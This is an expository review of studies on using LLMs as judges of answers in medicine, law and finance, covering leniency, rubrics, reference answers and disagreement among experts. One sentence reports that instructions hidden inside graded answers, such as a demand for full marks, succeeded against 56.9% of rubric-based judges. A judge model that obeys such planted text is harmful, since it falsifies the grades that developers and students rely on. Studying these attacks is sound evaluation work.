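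The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One answer suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. A psychologist called it harmful because patients who arrive with a fixed idea of their condition may be wrong. The judge often overlooked such dangers and repeated details from the prompt and the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The experts sometimes valued detail too, but one psychologist preferred a short reply because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information might cause needless worry.

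Laypeople recruited online agreed with the judge on 80% of the overall choices in both fields, more often than the experts did. The "expert" prompt lowered the laypeople's agreement to 76%. Szymanski and colleagues suspect the reason is that developers train models mostly on laypeople's preferences. They didn't test this, but the result adds to the case against validating a judge on crowd labels.

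### Generous scores and familiar answers

Judges also tend to give higher scores than experts. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* using MentalAlign-70k, a dataset of 1,000 messages from people seeking support, each with one human reply and nine from LLMs. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, which gave 70,000 ratings for each LLM judge.

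| Attribute | Judges' average minus experts' average | Consistency with experts (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | .85 to .95 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | .86 to .92 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | .84 to .91 |
| Helpfulness | +0.43 to +0.75 | .73 to .90 |
| Understanding | +0.03 to +0.40 | .36 to .87 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | .31 to .73 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | .26 to .69 |

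Each range covers the four judges, and 26 of the 28 differences are positive. The ICC here, like a correlation, is unaffected if a judge scores higher or lower than the experts by a constant amount. It shows whether the judge and the experts rank the models that wrote the replies similarly after averaging over all the conversations.

Subtracting the average inflation would remove only part of the error in the scores. GPT-4o's empathy ratings had a mean squared error of 1.39, and the average inflation of 0.82 points accounts for 0.67 of that (0.82²). After the subtraction, ratings would still typically be off by about 0.85 points on a five-point scale. An error of that size may not matter when comparing two models over 1,000 conversations, but it does when a developer wants to know whether a particular reply was acceptable.

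Badawi and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably automate safety ratings. The low ICCs for safety are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. When items differ as little as they did on safety, an ICC tends to be low even if the judge is no worse at spotting danger. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the judges would catch a dangerous reply, and it gives no grounds for relying on them to do so.

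More instructions can make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, when judges had long guidance instead of a basic prompt, the share of their errors that were too lenient fell from 81% to 52%, but the total number of errors rose from 406 to 475. There were about 80 fewer lenient errors and about 150 more strict ones. Leniency also varied by model, accounting for 87% of GLM-5.3's errors but 54% of those of Claude Haiku 4.5 at default effort.

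The evidence on whether LLM judges prefer long answers is mixed. Nagl lists this preference among their known faults, and the judge in the study by Szymanski and colleagues often cited detail as the reason for its judgments. But in a University of Passau experiment on written exam answers, reported by the German science news service idw, GPT showed no significant preference for longer answers or for AI-written ones. It ranked answers about as well as the human examiners but marked them more generously, in some cases by almost a whole grade.

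A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to separate from its lack of knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, especially when they had no reference answer or had written it themselves. The judges may favor a familiar style, or they may repeat the mistakes they made when answering. An expert reference narrowed the gap, which suggests that repeated mistakes explain at least part of it.

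### Legal answers without a solution

Some of the weakest results come from law. In *On the Suitability of pre-trained foundational LLMs for Analysis*, Wendlinger, Braun and colleagues (2024) had language models grade German students' solutions to a criminal-law case. According to Nagl, the open models in the study received some graded examples but no sample solution or marking scheme. Their grades had a near-zero or even negative correlation with those of the research assistants who had marked the scripts.

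LLM judges had the same difficulty with short answers to legal questions. LeMAJ (2025), a method for checking such answers that Nagl reviews, was compared with a baseline judge that scored each answer's correctness as a whole. The baseline's correlation with legal experts was between .02 and .08. LeMAJ first splits the answer into separate points, so an answer that a tenant may end a lease early, but only after the first year and with three months' notice, would contain three. LeMAJ then checks each point against the source material and looks for omissions, still without a reference answer. This raised the correlation to .26 on the study's own data and .70 on tasks from LegalBench, a public benchmark.

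The experts also agreed with one another more when they graded the separate points (.88) than when they graded whole answers (.77). Part of the baseline's problem was therefore the task itself, because a single score for a partly right answer depends on how much each part counts. Splitting the answer allows each part to be checked but, as Nagl points out, doesn't settle how much each should count. The method can also still fall far short, as the .26 shows.

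General criteria can sometimes work in law. Nagl reviews a study of German court press releases in which an LLM judge with five general criteria ranked ten systems almost exactly as experts did, with a correlation of .94. Like the ICCs in the mental-health study, that correlation applies to systems, not single texts, and many errors on single texts cancel out in an average.

### Missing knowledge and missing criteria

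These failures have two causes. A judge can lack knowledge, such as the accounting rule for low-value leases, or criteria, such as how many marks to deduct for a missed issue. A stronger model should fix the lack of knowledge but not the lack of criteria.

GradeLegal (2026), another study in Nagl's review, allows a rough comparison of grading with and without expert material. It reused the German criminal-law exam scripts and added a public-law mock exam. With neither a sample solution nor a marking scheme, the judge's weighted kappa with the human grades was .31 in criminal law and .58 in public law. The 2024 models had achieved almost no agreement on the same criminal-law scripts, so the earlier failure was probably due in part to weaker models. With both the solution and the scheme, the newer judge's kappa rose to .60 in criminal law and .91 in public law.

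The test is rough because the two studies used different measures of agreement and there were only 87 scripts. Expert material also didn't help every model, since the sample solution and the scheme raised GPT-5's agreement but lowered GPT-5.1's. The sample solution supplies knowledge as well as criteria, so the second step doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria.

A strong model can also guess some criteria, since examiners and clinicians have published extensively on what they look for. The .58 in public law would be hard to explain otherwise. But the model can't infer a choice that competent people make differently. Jha's medical partners, for example, preferred a chatbot that errs toward caution. A developer with equally good medical advice could have chosen otherwise, so the judge has to be told which choice applies.

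An LLM judge can grade far more leniently than experts even when it has the correct legal analysis and most of their criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had language models sit the Polish qualifying exam for the board that hears appeals about public contracts. An LLM judge, given the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three. Nagl attributes the difference to cardinal errors, mistakes serious enough to fail an answer whatever its other merits. A judge that adds up points for each criterion can give such an answer a high score unless someone has told it which errors are fatal. Nobody has yet tested whether such a rule would have changed the result.

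## Reference answers and rubrics written by experts

For each question, an expert has to specify only once what an answer must contain and which errors make it unacceptable. A judge can then apply these criteria to every answer from every version of the application.

That document can be a reference answer, which works best when there is one right result, such as the $7,875 in the lease question, and less well when good answers can differ. Nagl describes a benchmark of German case solutions in which the judge compared each solution with a reference. Apart from presentation, the judge disagreed with the human graders most about results reached by a different line of reasoning. A rubric can avoid this problem because it lists what any good answer needs, but writing one takes more decisions.

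### Writing a rubric

Suppose a parent asks a health chatbot what to do about a six-week-old baby who has a temperature of 38.4°C but is feeding normally. A physician who writes a rubric for this question starts with the task. The reader is a worried parent, and the chatbot can't examine the baby. The next step is the expected content. A baby this young with a fever needs emergency care even if it seems well, and a good answer also explains why and names the signs that call for an ambulance. Then come the errors. Aspirin, for example, can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. Finally, the physician gives each item a weight and tries the rubric on two answers:

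| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to emergency care now | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Explains that fever can be the only sign of a serious infection at this age | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Names signs that call for an ambulance, such as trouble breathing | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Uses words that a worried parent can follow | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests aspirin | −8 | 0 | −8 |
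| **Total, out of 20** | | **12** | **12** |

Answer A is one sentence telling the parent to go to an emergency department at once. Answer B does everything well but adds that some aspirin would bring the temperature down on the way. Both score 60%, although only A is safe. A bigger penalty would give B a lower score than A, but in a longer rubric B could still earn enough points elsewhere to offset it. A safer solution is a gate, a criterion that sets the score to zero if the answer fails it, whatever else the answer contains.

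The physician must also decide which alternatives are acceptable. Advice to call an emergency number clearly meets the first criterion, but "see your doctor today" is borderline. A second physician can find such cases by grading a few real answers with the draft rubric. If the two physicians read the criterion differently, its wording is too vague for a judge as well.

Alternative answers are harder to handle in law, where a defensible decision on one issue can mean that the next one never arises. Nagl gives an example in which issue A is worth four points and issue B, which arises only if the answer on A is yes, is worth six. A candidate who argues well for "no" never reaches B. Marking that solution out of ten caps it at 40%, while marking it out of four gives full marks for a much shorter piece of work, so the examiner has to set a rule for such cases.

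If "no" is the wrong answer on A, many of the later steps will also differ from the expected solution. German examination law forbids penalising the same error twice, so a judge should assess those steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. A valuation spreadsheet has the same problem when one wrong revenue figure carries through to every later cell. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative paths or follow-on errors.

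Experts also find faults in a rubric after grading has begun. Nagl recommends numbering the rubric's versions and regrading every earlier answer on the criteria that changed. Otherwise a new version of an application may seem better only because the rubric became more lenient.

### What experts include

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria from experts, lay users and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, and the ten lay users had received help from such professionals. They and five LLMs wrote criteria for three prompts in each field, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three model-written answers. Some of the nutrition criteria show how the groups differed:

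| Prompt | Dietitian | Lay user | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assesses the added sugar and its potential impact in detail |
| Crohn's disease | Sets a daily fluid target in ounces of half the body weight in pounds | Explains what the disease is and does | Gives clear, actionable advice suited to a 25-year-old woman |
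| Weight loss | Does not include specific diets such as keto or intermittent fasting | Gives examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |

A judge can apply the dietitian's cereal criterion without knowing anything about nutrition, because it only has to compare numbers. But to apply the LLM's criterion on weight loss, it must already know which diets are harmful or unsustainable. Criteria like the dietitian's are the main way an expert's rubric can make up for knowledge the judge lacks.

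Reading the answers changed the criteria. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after seeing an answer that recommended them. Lay users reacted mostly to unclear explanations, but also to gaps. The LLMs tended to turn whatever the answers contained into criteria, so an error in an answer could become part of the standard. Their criteria sometimes contradicted the experts' criteria. When a student needed a hint, one teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, but an LLM's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. A judge using that criterion would reward an answer for giving away the solution.

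It therefore makes sense for experts to write criteria before they see any answers and to revise them afterwards. The first draft reflects what they know about the task, and the revision covers mistakes they didn't expect.

The study covered neither law nor finance, and nutrition is only close to medicine. The LLMs dated from 2023 and 2024 and had minimal instructions, so LLMs may be able to write better criteria than the study's did. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether any group's criteria made a judge more accurate.

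A precise criterion can also be wrong. The fluid rule would require 90 ounces a day, about 2.7 litres, for someone who weighs 180 pounds. Another dietitian might set a different target, but a judge using this rubric would mark down every answer that gave it. When one expert writes the rubric, that expert's habits become the standard for thousands of grades, so having a second expert review it matters more than it would for a single grade.

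### Yes-or-no criteria and scales

Finance rubrics often need more than yes-or-no judgments. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) sets 25 tasks in which an AI agent builds a complete financial spreadsheet from company filings. In one, a private equity firm considers a leveraged buyout (a takeover financed largely with debt) of the games company Electronic Arts. The rubric begins with a pass-or-fail check, and a spreadsheet that uses the wrong filings or mixes up fiscal periods scores zero.

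One of the later criteria concerns the price of the company's shares. At $210 each for 260 million shares, the total is $54.6 billion. The rubric describes four levels:

| Points | What the spreadsheet shows |
|---|---|
| 25 | The correct value, with every step of the share count visible |
| 15 | About the right value, with a minor error in the treatment of share options |
| 10 | About the right value, but with the share count typed in and no working |
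| 0 | A materially wrong value, or a wrong or missing share count |

Someone comparing only the final figure with a reference would give full marks to a spreadsheet that deserves 10 points out of 25. The finance professional who wrote the rubric deducted points according to how much work an error would take to repair. A number without its calculation takes a lot of work to repair because a reviewer has to rebuild the calculation before relying on it.

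LLM judges and human graders tend to agree more on yes-or-no criteria. Nagl reports lower agreement with partial credit and finer scales, and almost perfect agreement between experts on yes-or-no criteria written by experts. Part of this advantage arises because yes-or-no criteria discard information. Suppose one grader gives a spreadsheet valuing a company's shares 25 points and another gives it 10. If the criterion is only whether the value is about right, both say yes and agree perfectly, but they still disagree about whether the spreadsheet is usable.

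A developer can keep most of that information by asking separate questions, such as whether the value is right and whether the spreadsheet shows how it arrives at the share count. Nagl warns, however, that splitting criteria ever more finely doesn't always help. The judge also needs the options "does not apply" and "cannot tell". Without them, the law candidate who never reached issue B would fail every criterion under it.

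### Reusing physicians' criteria

The best-known expert rubrics are those of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Its 262 physicians wrote an average of almost ten criteria per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. One criterion gives seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The judge model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total.

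Others can apply these criteria to applications that the physicians never saw. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used them to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. The study's coders had no clinical expertise, and checking the 41,180 criteria by hand would have taken even physicians a very long time. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring much higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%).

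The overviews scored low on completeness partly because the physicians had written their criteria for an assistant in conversation with a user, whereas an overview is a summary of about 280 words. Google could reasonably argue that a search summary doesn't need everything a physician would say, but harmful claims are harder to defend this way. Where the rubric named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. This share doesn't include harmful claims that no physician had anticipated.

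These results also depend on GPT-4.1 applying the criteria correctly. Agnoli and colleagues compared its grades with physicians' grades on 3,000 examples and found a macro-F1 of .707, compared with .681 between physicians. Random guessing would give .5 at most, so .707 is far from perfect, but the physicians' own disagreement limits the score a judge can reach. The examples came from HealthBench, so they are only indirect evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades search summaries.

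### How much expert criteria improve the judge

*FrontierFinance* reports one of the largest gains. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first graded the spreadsheets using a short guideline written by someone without financial expertise. The guideline described six bands between 0 and 100, from total failure to client-ready, and listed data, completeness, formulas and presentation as factors to consider. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades was .20 with this guideline and .63 with the expert rubrics.

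People graded only ten tasks because each took more than two and a half hours to grade. Each task had three spreadsheets, two made by AI agents and one by a finance professional. Even if the correlations were calculated from all 30 spreadsheets, a simple 95% interval would run from about .34 to .81 for the higher correlation and from about −.17 to .53 for the lower one. An improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

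The two conditions differed in more than expertise. The expert rubrics were also far more detailed, with up to 140 scoring criteria, and the judge worked through them category by category instead of giving one overall score. A detailed rubric written by a careful layperson might have produced some of the same gain. The human graders used the expert rubrics too, so the judge's scores may have moved closer to theirs partly because both were now following the same criteria.

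The rubric also reduced the training that human graders needed. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, data annotators with finance degrees but little experience building such spreadsheets from scratch graded most of the AI agents' work. A finance analyst supervised them, and their scores correlated at .97 with the lead expert's.

Even with the rubric, the judge was too lenient. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% over all 25 tasks, while the human graders gave it 70.9% on the ten they graded. The sets of tasks differ, but the judge also gave higher scores than the human graders when both graded the same AI-written spreadsheets.

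In law, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, separated the effect of a rubric from that of a sample solution. They tested 27 models on the 71 criminal-law and 16 public-law scripts. The table shows weighted kappa between four of the models and the human graders:

| Model and subject | Neither | Rubric only | Sample solution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, criminal law | .31 | .56 | .39 | .60 |
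| GPT-5, public law | .58 | .85 | .79 | .91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criminal law | .16 | .48 | .43 | .57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public law | .57 | .86 | .68 | .88 |
| GPT-5.2, criminal law | .31 | .30 | .47 | .43 |
| GPT-5.2, public law | .36 | .69 | .62 | .87 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | .18 | .15 | .15 | .09 |
| GPT-5.1, public law | .60 | .40 | .47 | .36 |

In both subjects, the rubric helped more than the sample solution on average across the models, and for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro individually. Al Zubaer and colleagues also consider a rubric less work to write than a full solution. The rubric is therefore probably the better choice for an examiner with time to write only one, although GPT-5.2 gained more from the solution in criminal law.

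GPT-5.1 got worse in both subjects, by more than the variation between its three runs. Several smaller models remained close to chance even with both documents. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, reached only .06 in criminal law and .17 in public law. A developer therefore has to test the specific combination of model and documents.

The public-law result of .91 matches the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who had his rubric, but it comes from only 16 scripts. The instructor wrote the exam, the sample solution and the rubric, and his grades were the standard for judging the model. A model with his rubric could therefore match his grades by learning his preferences, even if other examiners did not share them.

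The criminal-law scripts provide a better test because the research assistants who graded them had only the sample solution. A legal expert wrote the rubric later, from the instructor's guidance. Even so, that rubric alone raised GPT-5's kappa from .31 to .56. Some of the rise may come from the marking instructions that came with the rubric, which were not in the minimal prompt. The rubric may also have weighted issues differently than the instructor intended, which could explain part of the gap between criminal and public law. The criminal-law solutions were also more than four times as long as the public-law ones.

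Rubrics led to a similar gain in the grading of American law exams. Nagl reviews a study of 205 scripts from four final exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at .66 to .80 when it had only a general prompt, and at .78 to .93 when it had the professors' rubrics.

### When the judge has the criteria and still fails

The Polish procurement exam shows how little official criteria can achieve, even together with the correct legal analysis. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* breaks down the points that the examining committee and the judge, GPT-4o, gave to the three failed judgments:

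| Criterion (maximum points) | Committee | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 1 to 18 | 15 to 18 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 4 to 8 | 25 to 27 |
| Logic of the ruling (10) | 0 to 7 | 9 to 10 |
| Language and style (10) | 3 to 7 | 8 |

For the two better judgments, the judge and the committee were only one point apart on language and style. Most of the difference came from the law and the facts. The judge gave all three judgments 28 of 30 points for their use of legal provisions. The committee, which had found irrelevant and even non-existent articles among the citations, gave them none. The judge couldn't rank the judgments properly either. The committee scored the weakest one 29 points below the best, but the judge put them only three points apart.

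The wording of the criteria probably contributed to this. The criterion on legal provisions is whether the judgment relies on laws that exist, are necessary and apply to the case. That is enough for an experienced procurement lawyer, who knows which provisions those are, but an LLM judge has to work out from the legal analysis which articles are required and then check every citation. Criteria that experts write for one another can thus leave out knowledge that an LLM judge needs. The Electronic Arts rubric, by contrast, describes four levels for a single calculation.

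This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. With three judgments and an older judge model, the study can't establish how often such failures happen. The committee's comments, as the paper reports them, aren't entirely consistent. The committee faulted one judgment for naming a panel of one member instead of three, and another for naming several members when the case required one.

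Reference answers can fail in a similar way. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write their own answers. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared these with the official answers. Medical experts, who could also see the official answers, graded 743 of the models' answers, and Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts was .65.

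The experts accepted 220 answers and the judge accepted 270. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the judge accepted about 83 of the 523 answers the experts rejected and rejected about 33 of the 220 they accepted. Its sensitivity and specificity were therefore both around 85%. In a medical application, accepting about one in six unacceptable answers would be a serious weakness.

A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The experts had paid attention to errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the judge relied more on surface overlap with the official answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the response. Some responses addressed the question but added something wrong. For example, the chatbot that advised taking the baby to hospital also suggested aspirin. Others used nonexistent medical terms, including mixtures of Polish and Latin.

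Some errors came from the questions rather than the judge, because without the original options, some questions had a second valid reading that the official answer didn't cover. The experts also discarded 167 of the 1,200 items they received, mainly because the questions were poor or outdated. Experts therefore need to review an official answer again when the question changes format, and periodically even when it doesn't.

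Adding a criterion such as "contains no other clinically relevant error" would prompt the judge to check the rest of the answer. But the judge would then have to recognise such errors from its own knowledge, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary. Experts can list specific errors in advance, but only the ones they think of.

A rubric also doesn't protect a judge from manipulation. Nagl cites a study of attacks that hid instructions in an answer, such as a request for full marks. 56.9% of these attacks succeeded against judges that used rubrics.

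### Comparing two answers instead

JudgmentBench, a study that Nagl reviews, presents the most direct challenge to rubrics. It used a model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys graded some of the answers with rubrics and compared others in pairs. The ranking from the paired comparisons had a correlation of .91 with the intended levels, while the ranking from the rubric scores had a correlation of only .15. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' ranking better when it compared pairs (.38) than when it used the rubrics (.20).

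Attorneys wrote these rubrics, so expertise alone didn't make them good measures of quality. But the test favoured comparison, because the prompts made every aspect of an answer better or worse at once, and an overall impression was enough to rank the answers. Rubrics are better suited to real answers, which often differ in the issues they cover. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers beforehand. The advantage of comparison was also much smaller in automated evaluation, where the correlation of .38 was still low.

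Nagl's main reply is that a preference alone gives no reasons. Developers can't learn from it what to fix, or students what was missing. An answer's rank can also change when it is compared with different answers. Nor does a preference show whether the better answer is good enough, since an attorney could correctly prefer one contract review to another when both miss the key clause.

Comparison is therefore better for choosing between two versions of an application than for deciding whether either is fit for release. Comparison can also be combined with a rubric. In the study of American law exams, a judge that used the professor's rubric to compare pairs of answers did about as well as one that used it to score each answer separately. Nagl found no test of a judge that compares two answers and gives a reason for each criterion.

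## Disagreement among qualified experts

Another expert might have written a rubric or graded an answer differently, and many evaluations give no way to find out. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), for example, seven members of a law faculty graded models' answers, each in a different subject, so every grade is one person's view. If qualified experts often disagree, an LLM judge may match such grades only because it reproduces a grader's personal habits, or differ from them and still be right.

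The seriousness of a disagreement between experts depends on its cause. An expert may have overlooked a sentence, the question may leave out a fact that the verdict depends on, or two competent people may hold different but defensible views. A single agreement figure does not distinguish between these causes.

### What physicians disagree about

The largest set of evidence comes from HealthBench, whose physicians also graded models' answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of these physicians. Each verdict is a judgement of whether an answer meets one of 34 criteria that recur across the benchmark. The verdicts cover 29,511 pairings of an answer with a criterion. Graders disagreed on 22.5% of these pairings, nearly all of which had exactly two graders. Since 77% of the verdicts were "met", two physicians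 would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is just under .4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts by source:

| Source | Share of variation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say "met" more often than others, whatever they are grading |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
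| Everything else | 81.8% | Differences between answers, physicians' views of particular answers, and lapses |

The 2.4% means that physicians hardly differ in overall strictness, so a developer can't solve the problem by replacing the harsh graders. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A few bad criteria don't account for the disagreement either. The criterion affects how often answers pass, but it explains only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

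The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between good and bad answers, on which both physicians may agree. The split rate can be used to roughly separate the two. If two yes-or-no verdicts differ in a share d of cases, the variance between graders of the same case is d/2. With d at about 0.22, that is 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Very little of this comes from differences in strictness, so well over half of all the variation comes from physicians who are about equally strict in general but judge the same answer differently.

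Some of that disagreement has an identifiable cause. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group process among physicians had already established what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which graders split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

True medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree on how an answer should handle it. If a patient asks about a treatment whose long-term benefit is unknown, physicians who know the research can agree that a good answer states this. But if a patient asks how much ibuprofen is safe without mentioning age or kidney function, each physician has to imagine the patient. One might picture a healthy adult and accept an answer that gives the usual dose, while another might picture an elderly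 person with kidney disease and reject it, even though they may have no medical disagreement.

That explanation is plausible, but the analysis didn't test it directly. The conversations with missing context may also have had more contentious criteria, since disagreement was highest (30.0%) in the part of HealthBench about asking for context. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so better-specified questions would remove some of the disagreement but leave most of it.

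Nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement reflects stable differences of opinion, because no physician graded the same case twice. Lapses and changes of mind could explain much of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline category, repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

In ClinConsensus, two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly attending physicians, graded the same answers from 11 models, producing 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The groups were again similarly strict overall, marking 51% and 54% of criteria as met. But their agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. Macro-F1 between the groups was .837 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .706 for Kimi K2.5.

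Zheng and colleagues found that the low figures often came from plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or what follow-up the patient needed. If a criterion requires a follow-up plan and the answer says to "keep an eye on it", one physician gives credit for what the answer implies and another doesn't. Because agreement depends on the answers being graded, a developer who measures it on one application can't assume it will be the same for the next, even with the same experts and rubrics.

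### Analysts graded against one another

In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in finance. They collected spreadsheets in which professional analysts had independently valued the same company, then graded one analyst's work using another's as the answer key. Each comparison covered up to nine quantities, each with its own tolerance, such as 5% for forecast revenue and 10% for the value per share. Across 108 comparisons, the median score was 0.33, or about a third of the points.

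Agreement was highest on a quantity that analysts can look up and lowest on one that they have to build from several estimates:

| Quantity | What it is | Within tolerance | Within three times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | Return on safe government bonds | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | The analyst's forecast | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium | Extra return that investors expect from shares | 42% | 81% |
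| Tax rate | Rate applied to the company's profits | 32% | 66% |
| Beta | How strongly the share moves with the market | 27% | 67% |
| Terminal growth | Growth assumed after the forecast period | 27% | 47% |
| Value per share | The result of the valuation | 24% | 53% |
| Discount rate | Rate that converts future cash into today's money | 13% | 56% |

Analysts agreed least on the discount rate, partly because it combines several of the other figures. They calculate it from the risk-free rate, the risk premium, beta, the tax rate and the cost of the company's debt, so a difference in any of these affects the result. Two analysts' discount rates typically differed by 1.47 percentage points, nearly three times the tolerance of half a point.

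A gap of that size can change a valuation substantially. Suppose a company will produce $100 million in cash next year and the amount will grow by 2% a year forever. At a discount rate r, the company is worth 100 / (r − 0.02) million dollars, which is $1.67 billion at 8% and $1.34 billion at 9.47%. Two analysts who disagreed only on the discount rate could differ by a fifth on the value, twice the answer key's tolerance.

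Not all of this disagreement comes from judgment. Analysts take the risk-free rate from yields that governments publish, yet a third of the comparisons of that rate fell outside the tolerance, probably because some analysts had chosen different bonds or worked at different dates. Lu and colleagues therefore looked separately at valuations built from the same fiscal year's data. The median stayed at 0.33, and the two share values differed by more than 10% in all 14 comparisons. Two valuations that use the same annual accounts can still be months apart, so this check only reduces the timing problem.

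Widening the tolerances is a poor fix. When every tolerance was multiplied by four, a third of the comparisons still scored below 0.70. Tolerances that wide would also let through a great deal of bad work, because the test would accept any value between $60 and $140 for a share that the first analyst valued at $100.

Lu and colleagues' alternative is GAUGE, a benchmark based on 1,001 professional valuation spreadsheets. Code checks the mechanical parts of a valuation, which have a single right answer, such as whether the forecasts contain live formulas. Any of eight serious failures caps the score. One spreadsheet passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years, so it could score no more than 40 out of 100. An LLM judge uses written descriptions of each level to grade qualities without a single right answer, such as whether the revenue forecast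 follows from how the company makes money.

For quantities such as the discount rate, GAUGE uses a range taken from practice. A rate gets full marks if it is reasonably close to the one used by the analyst who valued the company and lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the rates that professionals used in the same industry. If these conditions leave a range of 7.5% to 10.5%, an application that uses 8% or 10% gets full marks. GAUGE gives partial marks for rates that fall outside the range by up to half its width, so 6.5% gets partial marks and 4% gets none.

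Industry ranges also misclassify some values. Lu and colleagues tested the ranges on companies they had left out when setting them. The ranges accepted 80.8% of the values that professionals had used. When the researchers shifted those values by twice the usual difference between analysts, the ranges rejected 66.1% of them.

A value inside the range also doesn't show that an agent reasoned its way to it, since the agent can gain points by knowing the usual number. When Lu and colleagues gave AI agents a table of typical assumptions for each industry, the agents' scores for valuation judgment rose by 4.0 points, while their scores for the mechanical parts didn't change.

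Expertise can still be measured when professionals disagree. Among 55 people who attempted the same tasks as the agents, senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2, and every senior analyst outscored every junior. When three experts graded work against the written descriptions that the LLM judge uses, they agreed with one another 89.4% of the time. Professionals can disagree about the right discount rate and still largely agree on whether a valuation is well made, and agreement about quality is more useful for an evaluation.

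### Law exams with and without a scheme

Averaging the grades of several experts makes them more reliable but can't settle a difference of principle. For the 17 American law professors, reliability was .58 for one grader and .96 for the average of all of them. By the formula given earlier, three professors would reach about .81. But if half of the profession rewards a bold argument and the other half marks it down, the average of many grades will reliably fall in the middle, at a grade few of the graders would give.

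German research gives a better idea of what a candidate experiences. Nagl describes a mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts on the 18-point scale. The graders had a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. That figure exaggerates the usual disagreement because it compares only the two most extreme grades. If the grades roughly followed a bell curve, two graders picked at random would differ by about two points. The pass mark is 4, so a two-point difference can still decide whether someone passes.

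Much of this spread seems to arise because graders don't know how many points each step is worth. In another German mock exam in public law, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a point scheme and 2.94 among those with one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the scheme reduced the spread by a little under half. Nagl cites British research in which shared criteria alone didn't make law marking consistent either.

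Experts disagree even on simple yes-or-no criteria. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys graded 341 such items and agreed with the majority verdict 83.4% of the time, with a kappa of .644. If each attorney's own vote counted towards the majority, the three must have split on about half of the items.

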